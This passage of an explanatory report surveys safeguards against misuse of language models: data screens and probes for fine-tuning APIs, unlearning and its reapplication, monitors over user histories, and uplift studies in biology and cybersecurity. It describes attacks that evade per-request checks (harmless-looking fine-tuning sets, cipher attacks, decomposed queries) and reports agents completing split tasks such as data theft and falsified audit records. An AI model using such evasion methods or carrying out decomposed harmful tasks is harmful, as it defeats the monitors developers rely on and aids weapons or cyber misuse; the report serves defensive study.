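Fine-tuning is a particularly serious threat to refusal training. According to *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), earlier research found that ten well-chosen examples could teach a model to answer harmful questions of any kind.

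### The developer's checkpoints

The developer can first stop an attack when the customer uploads the data. According to *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's service at the time rejected a dataset if too many of the examples broke the company's usage policies, or if the data was meant to make the model produce outputs that broke them.

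The developer can test a fine-tuned model before the customer gets it. A fixed set of hazardous questions may miss behaviour that appears only in response to unusual prompts. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* proposes a more flexible test, in which a language model reads the training data, questions both the original and fine-tuned models, and rates how likely it is that the customer meant harm.

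Once the customer is using the model, the developer can run a classifier on each exchange. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes a linear probe for this purpose. The developer can reject exchanges that score above a high threshold and send those in a middle band for review. The same probe can also help screen training examples.

### Harm that no single example contains

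Most of these checks judge one example or one exchange at a time. Davies and colleagues argue that such checks can't stop a careful attacker, however accurate they are. Their argument can be put in terms of a screen f, which gives an example x the value 1 if the screen rejects it and 0 if it doesn't. The developer has to let through the kinds of examples that honest customers send, or the service would be useless to them. If an attacker builds a dataset D entirely from such examples, then

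f(x) = 0 for every x in D

and the whole dataset passes, whatever the model learns from the examples in combination. A stricter screen would catch the attacker only by turning away honest customers as well. The same reasoning applies to a classifier that judges each exchange separately when the customer uses the model.

The argument depends on some legitimate requests containing harmful text, and OpenAI's published rules did allow requests to translate or classify such text. It also requires a model's ordinary answers to vary in harmless ways, so that no single answer looks out of place.

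The team tested the argument by fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, using multiple-choice questions about explosive devices and copyright infringement. The fine-tuned model answered 60 of 61 new explosives questions correctly. The team then added two monitors of its own, one for breaches of OpenAI's rules and one for suspicious exchanges, but 59 correct answers still got through. The same monitors blocked between two thirds and three quarters of the exchanges in two older attacks that hide harmful content in encoded text, which looks unusual even when a monitor can't decode it.

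These results cover only multiple-choice answers, and using this method to get full instructions from a model might damage its abilities. Davies and colleagues don't consider this the most practical attack. A monitor that compared many examples or exchanges might spot the pattern, but training sets can be very large and an attacker can mix in irrelevant material. The team expects such auditing to be expensive and raise many false alarms.

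### Reading the activations of the fine-tuned model

Sel and colleagues found that fine-tuning could defeat text classifiers, including Anthropic's, with little loss of the model's capability. They also tested whether probes could detect harmful questions that the text classifiers had missed. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful question scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect detector).

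The probes scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on the fine-tuned models, but between 0.27 and 0.46 on the original models, no better than guessing. The original models couldn't interpret the disguised questions, so their activations contained nothing useful for the probes. A fine-tuned model has to interpret a question to answer it, and the probes can detect this in its activations. The same text may therefore be harmless when given to one model and hazardous when given to another, and a classifier that reads only the text can't detect the difference.

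A high AUC doesn't guarantee a usable safeguard. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is hazardous, and a probe flags 99% of the hazardous exchanges and 2% of the rest. This probe could have an AUC in the range Sel and colleagues report. In a million exchanges, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 20,000. The developer would need a second check to tell them apart, and a text classifier that the attack already defeats would be a poor choice.

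The test material was also artificial, with probes trained on plain-text questions from WMDP-Bio and a general academic test, so the experiment can't show how often they would stop a drug company's ordinary work. Sel and colleagues tried several ways of training a model to evade the probes, and none meaningfully reduced detection. However, they cite other research in which attackers disguised a model's activations and cut a detector's success from 100% to zero. They list false alarms and deliberate evasion among the questions that need more study.

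Cunningham and colleagues' final system decides whether to block an exchange by a weighted sum of the probe's score and the text classifier's score. A low score from the text classifier pulls the total down, so the system may let through an exchange that the probe alone would have stopped. A developer might therefore want to give the probe more weight on customers' fine-tuned versions of the model.

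### What changes when the knowledge is missing

The attack on GPT-4o extracted knowledge that the model already had, using about a thousand short fine-tuning examples. Davies and colleagues kept only explosives questions on which GPT-4o and two other models agreed once jailbroken. They suspect that the fine-tuning only taught the model a new way to express answers it was already computing.

A model that never learned hazardous virology has no hazardous answers on the subject for fine-tuning to release. A customer would have to supply the virology in the training data, where a data screen is designed to detect it. The customer would also need a lot of it, because O'Brien's filtered models resisted training on a large collection of hazardous papers. Even a screen that missed one paper in ten would flag most of them.

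This is an inference that has not been tested directly. O'Brien's team trained its models with no screen, and Davies and Sel both used models that had not been filtered to remove hazardous knowledge. A customer might disguise the papers to get them past a screen, but the model would then have to learn a new subject from disguised text. That is presumably harder than revealing something it already knows, though how much harder is unknown.

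The screen also has to distinguish an attacker from a vaccine company, which may have good reasons to upload many of the same papers. Rejecting every such upload would turn away some of the customers who have the most use for a specialised model. The developer could verify customers' identities and let known companies through, but the protection would then depend on that check as well as on the removal of hazardous knowledge from the model.

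Screening the training data doesn't help if the model's hazardous knowledge is only suppressed, because training on Wikipedia articles can bring it back, and no reasonable screen would reject those. An unlearned model on a hosted service therefore needs some other protection against fine-tuning.

### Reapplying unlearning

One option is to unlearn again after the customer has finished. McKinney and colleagues tested this with their method, K-FADE, which raises the model's error on hazardous text while changing its answers to ordinary text as little as possible. Leaving out some scaling, each step is

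θ ← θ + η · G⁻¹g

Here θ is the model's weights, η is the step size, and g is the direction that most quickly raises the error on hazardous text. The matrix G measures how much a small change in the weights disturbs the model's answers to ordinary text. Multiplying by its inverse, G⁻¹, shrinks the step in the directions where those answers are most sensitive.

In a hypothetical model with two weights, hazardous text pushes both equally, so g = (1, 1), but ordinary answers are 100 times as sensitive to the first weight. The step then moves the first weight a hundredth as far as the second. For a real model, the number of entries in G would be the square of the number of weights, so the team uses a compact approximation.

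Eight of these steps, four for biology and four for cybersecurity, lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Bio score from 64.3% to 30.1%. Its score on general academic questions fell from 58.4% to 57.2%. RMU did about as well on both tests, but K-FADE changed the model's answers to everyday instructions about 40% less than RMU did.

The team then fine-tuned the unlearned models for 200 steps on Wikipedia text, harmless biology papers or a small set of hazardous papers. Nearly all of the performance on WMDP-Bio came back. K-FADE resisted the Wikipedia text better than RMU did, but it gave way to training on related papers. To restore the unlearning, the team added the original change back to the weights:

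new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

Suppose unlearning lowered one weight from 0.50 to 0.42, so the stored change is −0.08. If a customer's training then raises that weight to 0.51, adding the change brings it down to 0.43. The developer computes the change once and can add it to every customer's version, which takes far less work than running the unlearning procedure again.

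Reapplying the change lowered the WMDP-Bio scores again, even for models that had been trained on the hazardous papers, and K-FADE's change worked much better than RMU's. The protection depends on the developer keeping control of the weights. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can fine-tune it without adding the change back, and McKinney and colleagues say K-FADE is not an effective defence in that case.

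The test was fairly gentle, with one model of seven billion parameters and 200 training steps. It measured accuracy on hazardous questions, not how much of the customer's own training survives the correction. K-FADE can make a model produce gibberish on a narrow range of subjects, with cell biology, virology and genetics among the worst affected. If a hospital laboratory fine-tuned a model on its own virology data, the developer's correction might spoil the result.

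It is also unclear how well the method would work against a customer who expected the correction. That customer can't see the stored change, but could try different training sets until one produced a model that was still useful after the developer added the change.

### Which models customers can fine-tune

OpenAI is narrowing access to its hosted fine-tuning service, which Davies and colleagues attacked. Its *Deprecations* page describes how self-serve fine-tuning ends in stages. The model retirements in the table come from TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

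| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer create new ones |
| 23 October 2026 | The reasoning model o4-mini shuts down |
| 6 January 2027 | Remaining customers lose the ability to create new fine-tuned models |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions leave the service for developers |

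Customers can keep using a fine-tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model. Someone who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 in the first days of January 2027 will therefore be able to use the result for little more than a week.

OpenAI already limited which models customers could fine-tune. In May 2026 a customer wrote in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, that only versions of GPT-4.1 could be trained on examples and only o4-mini could be trained on rewards. If that was right, customers could not fine-tune any GPT-5 model, let alone the flagship models OpenAI released later that year, and an attacker using the service would have had only models about a year old. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models lag hosted ones by six to twelve months, so an attacker may have found an open-weight model that was just as capable and could be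 fine-tuned without any screening of the training data.

Other developers have offered fine-tuning too. The 2024 services that Davies and colleagues cite include one from Google for its Gemini models and one on Amazon's cloud for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a small model. A company that offers fine-tuning may not offer it for its best model. Sel and colleagues fine-tuned the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, but several of them work at Anthropic or held fellowships there, so their experiment isn't evidence that the public could do the same.

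Sel and colleagues wrote in spring 2026 that developers did not yet offer unrestricted fine-tuning of their most capable models, and warned that the risk would grow if they did. Customers could then fine-tune models with dangerous abilities that open-weight models could not yet match.

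## Can either approach stop misuse built from harmless-looking requests?

Davies and colleagues argued that a screen judging fine-tuning examples one at a time can't catch harm that arises only when the examples are combined. People who can only send prompts can exploit the same weakness with decomposed queries, which are requests that each look harmless but whose answers together serve a harmful task. These queries need no jailbreak, because the developer wants the model to answer each one.

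### Harmless parts and a harmful whole

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define the attack formally. Let h be a harmful goal and q₁ to qₖ the requests:

{q₁, …, qₖ} ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i

The symbol ⊨ means "is enough to accomplish". The requests together are enough for the goal, and no single request is.

As a harmless analogy, suppose a woman wants to know which of eight restaurants will host her surprise party, and her assistant model has instructions not to tell her. She has overheard that there will be forty guests, a vegan menu and a Monday date. In three separate conversations, she asks which of the restaurants seat forty, which have a vegan menu and which open on Mondays. Each answer is ordinary dining advice, but each halves the list, so after the third she knows the venue.

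Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a measure of how much such a set of answers gives away:

leakage = p(after) · log(p(after) / p(before))

Here p(before) and p(after) are the probabilities the attacker assigns to the correct forbidden answer before and after asking. The woman starts at 1/8. With base-2 logarithms, one answer raises this to 1/4, a leakage of 0.25, and all three raise it to 1, a leakage of 3. The answer about Mondays leaks 0.25 to someone who knows nothing else and 1 to someone who already has the other two answers. A classifier that reads only the exchange about Mondays can't distinguish these two people.

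The idea of building misuse from harmless-looking requests goes back to *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), which called it a mosaic prompt. The paper describes a forbidden text as permitted parts plus a structure that combines them. A user can request each part in a separate conversation, where a filter has no access to the other parts or the structure. Isaac Asimov had used a similar trick in fiction, with several robots each taking an innocent-looking step towards poisoning someone.

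This attack is limited because the attacker has to know the structure. If a model will print any letter of the alphabet, a user can make it spell out a weapon recipe, but only if the user already has the recipe. The woman could not have chosen her questions without overhearing the plans.

A second model can supply some of this expertise. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired a weak model with a stronger one that had safeguards. The weak model proposed harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. On malicious hacking scripts and a simulated manipulation task, the pair succeeded more often than either model alone.

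### How many pieces get past the safeguards

Glukhov, Han and colleagues took WMDP biology and chemistry questions that a filter model had flagged as unsafe and split them into smaller queries. In biology, this leaked about twice as much information as an automated jailbreak did and set off the filter less often. In chemistry, the advantage was statistically clear with only one of the two attacking models.

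Neither of these 2024 studies is good evidence about getting past refusals, because an attacker has no reason to split a question that the model will answer whole. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer more than 99.9% of WMDP questions when asked directly. It also reports that leading models did not refuse the example tasks from Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt's paper.

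Brown's team therefore built a harder test. A model rewrote WMDP questions into more dangerous ones, and the team kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, safety-trained models refused to answer it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 biology questions. The team made another 15 on cybersecurity.

The attacker in the biology test was a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored close to chance on its own. It could send twelve requests per question to the stronger model. The table compares asking directly, the best of four jailbreaks and the team's improved version of decomposed queries.

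| Stronger model | Direct question | Best jailbreak | Decomposed queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

Decomposition had its largest advantage on GPT-5, which resisted the jailbreaks best. GPT-5 answered only about 1% of the original questions but 48.3% of the sub-questions in the standard version of the attack, so its refusals still blocked about half of them. For models that refuse less, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a jailbreak worked better than decomposition.

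The gains in cybersecurity were smaller, partly because the models refused far fewer of those questions when asked directly, so there was less to gain from splitting them into harmless-looking requests. The team also repeated the biology test with stronger open-weight models as the attacker. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both by itself and with GPT-5's help, while help from Gemini 2.5 Pro still added 12 points. As unrestricted models improve, help from a hosted model adds less.

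These scores come from multiple-choice questions whose "correct" answers are the ones strong models agreed on. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests whole tasks instead. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 tasks for agents, which are models that use software tools to act on a user's behalf. The agents work in a simulated company with databases, code repositories, messaging and cloud storage. The tasks include falsifying audit records, financial crime and data theft. The researchers split each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average, and cleared the conversation history between them, so an agent could learn about earlier subtasks only from the changes they had left in the environment.

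Six of the seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given them whole. When the tasks were split, these six refused some part of only 5.5% to 16.6% of them, and their full completion rates rose from at most 2.8% to between 43% and 68%. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused few tasks in either form, and its completion rate doubled to 32%. Most of the remaining failures were ordinary errors in using the software.

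As a control, the team gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed. It didn't refuse any of them but failed to complete any, so removing refusals was not enough on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than their smaller counterparts, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading the transcripts, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed this to overthinking, which is not much of a safeguard.

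### Monitoring accounts instead of exchanges

A developer who judges every exchange separately can still limit the damage by answering less. Glukhov, Han and colleagues worked out what this would cost for a simple mechanism that sometimes returns a blank. The probability of a real answer is

t = min(1, ε / L)

where L is the most that any single answer could leak to any attacker the developer has in mind, and ε is the leakage the developer will accept. If L is 1 and ε is 0.1, the model answers one request in ten, and an honest user gets a tenth of the usual value. Leakage can add up over many questions, so ε has to shrink as the number of questions grows. The team also proved a more general limit. Any mechanism that caps leakage also caps how much an honest user can learn when that user's question overlaps with the attacker's.

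Linking requests to one another avoids some of this problem. Brown's team first tested Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier, without linking. Its AUC was 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on decomposed queries, not far above the 0.5 of guessing. Training it on examples of the attacks it would face raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76. The test was demanding because the harmless comparison prompts were also pieces of technical biology questions. Llama Guard is a general-purpose filter, and the team did not test the specialised CBRN classifiers that Anthropic uses.

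Brown and colleagues then extended the detector to use each user's whole history. They scored every request and saved up to 30 of the most suspicious, because an attacker could push incriminating requests out of a window of recent ones by sending many harmless ones. Each time a new request arrived, a model read the saved requests together and decided whether to block the user. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller trained Llama Guard.

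With the threshold set to catch 90% of misusers, between 81% and 87% of the flags were wrong. That share barely changed when only one in 4,000 of a misuser's requests was harmful, so the memory still worked when harmful requests were mixed with many harmless ones. Misusers are almost certainly rarer on a real service than in the test, so a larger share of flags would be wrong. A developer could use the flags to choose accounts for closer review, but automatically blocking flagged accounts would mostly affect honest customers.

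Pramod's team studied both whether and when a monitor flags harmful behavior. Their benchmark has about 6,200 agent transcripts, covering decomposed queries and a separate attack in which malicious instructions arrive through a tool. In each harmful transcript, the team marked a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside this window. The table shows results on decomposed queries for four monitors built on the open-weight model Gemma 4, each allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts.

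| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Everything so far, judging the overall intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Everything so far, judging the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that another model picks out | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. An alarm before the agent has done anything harmful is closer to a guess about the user, though a cautious developer might still welcome the early stop. The figures in the last column are also optimistic, because the team chose the thresholds on the same transcripts it scored. When it chose them on separate data, Gemma's figures fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

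Even the monitor that read one message at a time did fairly well here. An agent that does the whole job eventually has to take a harmful action that a monitor can detect, such as emailing stolen passwords. Someone who collects facts about chemistry does the last step at home, where the monitor can't observe it. Agents' actions can still be hard to judge one at a time. Three safety classifiers rated about 97% of the DecompBench subtasks harmless when given each one separately.

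Each transcript in Pramod's benchmark is a single session, so the results do not cover an attacker who spreads requests over several accounts. Brown and colleagues suggest identity or payment checks, which would make new accounts more expensive, and point out that switching between accounts may leave a detectable pattern. They cite Anthropic's report on a 2025 espionage campaign in which the attackers broke their intrusions into plausible requests. Anthropic responded partly by banning the accounts involved. Kothamasu and colleagues note that an attacker could also take each subtask to a different company's model. No single developer would then have the full history, even if it kept complete records of its own users.

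Some users' requests would look harmless even when viewed together. Brown and colleagues cite the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. According to press reports, he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Someone who asks those questions may be planning an attack, writing a thriller or preparing for a holiday.

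### Which pieces removal can take away

Removal doesn't depend on recognising anyone's intent. If a model never learned a fact, it can't supply that fact, however the requests are split up. But this stops an attack only when the attacker needs a piece that the developer has removed and can't get it elsewhere. An assistant that didn't know which restaurants open on Mondays would leave the woman with two candidates, and she could phone both.

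DecompBench is the clearest case in which removal would do almost nothing. Its tasks consist of steps such as querying a database, editing a file and sending a message, which involve no hazardous knowledge for a developer to filter out. A model that couldn't do these things would be useless as an office agent. Much of cybersecurity is similar, because attackers and defenders use the same programming skills.

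Removal could help more in biology. Brown's team found that the sub-questions produced activations in Llama-3-8B close to those for ordinary WMDP questions. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did little better than guessing on WMDP questions, at least when they could not see the answer options. A filtered model might therefore fail to answer many sub-questions that a classifier would let through as legitimate virology. This is an inference, since none of the three benchmarks compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one.

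Removing hazardous knowledge from the model would still leave gaps. The filters are meant to preserve general biology, so an attacker can ask for any piece they leave in. A capable model may also work out a missing piece from the others, or use one that the attacker finds and pastes into the prompt. Removing more of the neighbouring subjects would close some of these gaps, but students and vaccine researchers would lose the same knowledge.

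### Harmless answers as training data

An attacker can also use a hosted model's harmless answers to train an open-weight model. In January 2026 a team that included Anthropic researchers published a test of this, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*. They collected harmless chemistry answers from a more capable hosted model, fine-tuned open-weight models on them, and tested the results on eight chemical-weapons tasks. They expressed the gain as a share of the gap between the two models:

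gap recovered = (fine-tuned score − original score) / (frontier score − original score)

The frontier score came from a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap, and a much smaller Llama model recovered 24.7%. Training on chemistry textbooks, or on answers the open-weight models had written themselves, helped the models little or made them worse. After training, the attacker no longer needs the hosted model, so its developer can't cut off access to what the open-weight model has learned.

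Anthropic's 2025 demonstration classifiers didn't prevent the transfer. Llama recovered 49.0% of the gap with answers from the guarded system and 47.2% with answers from an unguarded model. The classifiers worked as designed, since the answers were harmless. Kaunismaa and colleagues conclude that developers would have to block everyday chemistry to stop the transfer.

A language model graded all of this work. Its preferences matched those of human chemical-weapons experts 88% of the time on a subset of four tasks, but it caught only about half of the mistakes the team planted in good answers. Nobody carried out any of the instructions, so the 38.8% is a gain in the quality of written answers and doesn't measure an attacker's chance of success.

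Removing weapons knowledge from the hosted model would probably have changed the result very little. In the main experiment, the team had already excluded chemicals that a model rated as useful for weapons, so a filtered model could still have given most of the remaining answers. In another comparison, Llama recovered 50.9% of the gap after training on harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 33.7% after training on harmless ones. This suggests that removal could eliminate the 17-point difference, but a classifier that blocks the harmful answers does the same.

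Removing some of the harmless chemistry might do more. Training answers helped less the further they were from the weapons tasks. Llama recovered 28.6% of the gap with answers from a slightly more distant part of chemistry, 16.9% with biology, and between 7% and 11% with the least related chemistry. Kaunismaa and colleagues find this somewhat promising because a developer might need to remove only the closest subjects, though drug and materials chemists also use those subjects in their ordinary work. The hosted model's capability also matters. Harmless answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus let Llama recover 71.1% of the same gap, more than harmful answers from the older model did.

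Filtering the open-weight model's own pretraining data might be more effective, because the hosted model's answers would then have less hazardous knowledge to build on. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted extended training on hazardous biology papers, so harmless answers alone might do little to supply the missing knowledge. Nobody has published a test of training a filtered model on a hosted model's harmless answers. An attacker could also choose to train one of the unfiltered open-weight models already available.

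## Which kinds of help to an attacker can each approach reduce?

The open-weight models in Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiment got better at weapons tasks by learning ordinary chemistry, so a model can help an attacker without reciting forbidden facts. It can also explain a published paper, work out why an experiment failed, plan a long project or write software. A classifier can reduce a kind of help only if it can recognise that help in the exchange. Removing documents works only if the model learned the ability mainly from documents that the developer can do without. The comparison below applies this reasoning to the main kinds of uplift, but experiments have tested only some of the entries.

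| Kind of help | Can a topic classifier recognise it? | Does removing documents take it away? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts and protocols | Usually, because the answer is about a hazardous subject | Mostly, if the filter finds nearly all the documents |
| Explaining public material | Often, but students ask for the same explanations | Partly, because an attacker can paste the material into the prompt |
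| Troubleshooting practical work | Only if the user mentions something hazardous | Very little, because harmless work uses the same techniques |
| Planning | Only if the goal is visible | Very little |
| General skills such as coding and reasoning | No, since it has to judge the user's purpose | No, unless the developer accepts a much weaker model |

### Facts about biology

Biology suits both approaches fairly well because some of its hazardous facts are specific and rare. One WMDP-Bio question asks which mutations researchers repeatedly observed when a strain of bird flu spread through the air between mammals. The answer came from experiments, and nobody could deduce it from a biology textbook. A filter can remove the relevant papers from the training data, and a classifier can recognise the subject. But another question asks what makes an agent effective for bioterrorism, and a model could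 answer much of it from general knowledge.

Some hazardous facts overlap with medicine. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering hardly affected scores on general benchmarks, but they left virology and medical genetics out of the academic questions because those subjects overlapped too much with WMDP-Bio. Their general scores are therefore good evidence that a developer can separate hazardous biology from history or physics, but weaker evidence that a developer can separate it from medicine.

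Filtering does less to stop a model from explaining material that an attacker already has. O'Brien's filtered models could answer questions about a passage in the prompt, but the team designed those questions to be trivial for anyone who had the passage. Explaining a difficult paper to a confused novice takes more background knowledge, and a filtered model might be worse at that.

Different attackers also lack different things. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known kinds of weapon. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having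 CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

Filtering out hazardous knowledge is better suited to the lower threshold, because a well-resourced team would mainly want a model for its scientific reasoning, which the developer can't filter out. Anthropic writes in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it expects the most substantial biological risks to come from long-running, autonomous research tasks. A classifier could still recognise such a project by its subject, unless the team split the work into harmless-looking requests.

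### What novices gained in a laboratory

A novice also needs more than facts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much language models help people do practical laboratory work. The 153 participants came from the Boston area, were mostly undergraduates, and had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

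The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They practised pipetting, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes, and measured RNA. The team told them the goals but gave them no protocols, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

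The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The team had planned for 40.4% with models and 18.8% with only the internet. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. At the internet group's completion rate, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

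After seeing the low completion rates, the team fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences between people and between tasks. In this model, access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%. This is weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance would provide.

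The models helped more with some steps than with others. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days earlier. More people in that group also reached each of the 22 steps the team tracked except finishing the DNA assembly, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. People with models requested their first materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

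Everyone in the trial could look up published protocols, but about 94% still failed to complete the central tasks, so access to facts was not the main obstacle for these novices. Access to a model helped most clearly with growing cells, a routine technique in drug development and cancer research. A developer could hardly remove knowledge of this technique without making the model much less useful to ordinary biologists, and there is no good reason for a classifier to block questions about why someone's cells are dying.

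Filtering might have reduced the help with other tasks. WMDP-Bio covers reverse genetics and viral vectors, and the participants produced a viral vector, so O'Brien's filters probably remove some of the relevant text. However, the models' own mistakes were most clearly an obstacle in DNA assembly, and a more capable model might make fewer of them. Choosing the right fragments requires careful analysis of the sequences supplied, so better general reasoning could improve it without additional hazardous facts.

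The trial does not show that rare facts are unimportant. Participants were making a harmless virus and received the sequences they needed, so the trial did not test how much supplying a missing hazardous fact would help someone with good laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues also simplified some of the work and supplied the laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up. They warn against treating the results as a worst case, since models and people's skill in using them are improving. The models in the trial are now more than a year old.

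### Why cybersecurity is harder

The skills used in cyberattacks overlap much more with ordinary work. If a program copies a user's input into memory without checking its length, an attacker may be able to exploit the mistake, and the programmer who fixes it has to understand the same code. A developer could remove published attack code and hacking manuals from the training data, but the model would still learn how programs fail from textbooks, bug reports and fixes. Removing those as well would make the model worse at programming.

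Anthropic has tried to limit a model's cyber skill during training while also using classifiers. ITPro quotes the company as saying it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" while training Claude Opus 4.7, but the quote doesn't include the method. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, the model also has safeguards that detect and block prohibited or high-risk cyber requests. Anthropic wanted to try these safeguards on a less capable model before releasing its stronger Mythos-class models more widely.

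Anthropic then avoided training Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Opus 5 still improved substantially at them, which Anthropic attributes to its greater general ability. In a company test reported by Quartz (2026), models look for flaws in software and then try to exploit them. Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, Anthropic's stronger cyber model. But Opus 5 produced working exploits in only 4 challenges, while Mythos 5 did so in 13.

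This is probably the best public evidence on limiting cyber skill in a highly capable model, but it concerns leaving out training on cyber tasks, which is a much milder step than filtering security text from the pretraining data. The general description of Opus 5's training data mentions filtering and classification but doesn't identify any hazardous subject that Anthropic removed. The two models may also differ in other ways, so the missing training may not explain the whole gap in exploitation. If it explains much of the gap, withholding such training may limit a model's ability to exploit the flaws it finds, even though it did little to limit finding them.

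The advantage could also be short-lived. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* described Opus 5.5, released two months after Opus 5, as the company's most capable cyber model yet. That improvement could come from cyber training, general improvement or both.

A classifier faces a related problem, because the code in a request rarely reveals what the user intends to do with it. Anthropic's rules for Opus 5 therefore rely on indirect signs. The classifiers let users look for vulnerabilities in source code, the code programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. They also block penetration testing and exploit writing. Anthropic reasons that attackers are more likely to work from binaries, and that defenders can often get the source code of the software they maintain.

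A classifier that uses access to source code to distinguish defenders from attackers will sometimes be wrong. Many attackers can read open-source code, and defenders often have to analyze malware without its source code. OpenAI lists malware analysis and reverse engineering binaries among the tasks for which it relaxes its classifiers for vetted defenders. A classifier therefore needs information about the user to tell whether such work is suspicious or routine.

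Developers can make false alarms less disruptive. The Hacker News (2026) reports that when a request to Claude Fable 5 triggers the classifiers, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic expects Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. According to the system card, Opus 5's safeguards differ from Fable 5's only in allowing vulnerability searches in source code. If so, many of Fable 5's interventions must have involved work that Anthropic now considers acceptable on Opus 5, which is worse at exploitation.

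In its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI lists a different mix of protections against cyber misuse: trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of abuse. The list does not include making the model less capable of cyberattacks. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations.

### Precise knowledge and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for precise facts but not for tendencies such as toxicity, because some harmful behaviour requires little special knowledge or skill.

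They proposed this to explain results that seemed to conflict. Lee and colleagues (2025) got results like O'Brien's when they trained models of up to 500 million parameters to imitate another model on filtered data. But when the two teams led by Maini and by Li filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. Both teams suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

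O'Brien and colleagues tested some of Maini's models and found them vulnerable to prompts containing examples of the unwanted behaviour. They concluded that the other teams' explanation is probably right about tendencies but doesn't apply to scientific and engineering facts.

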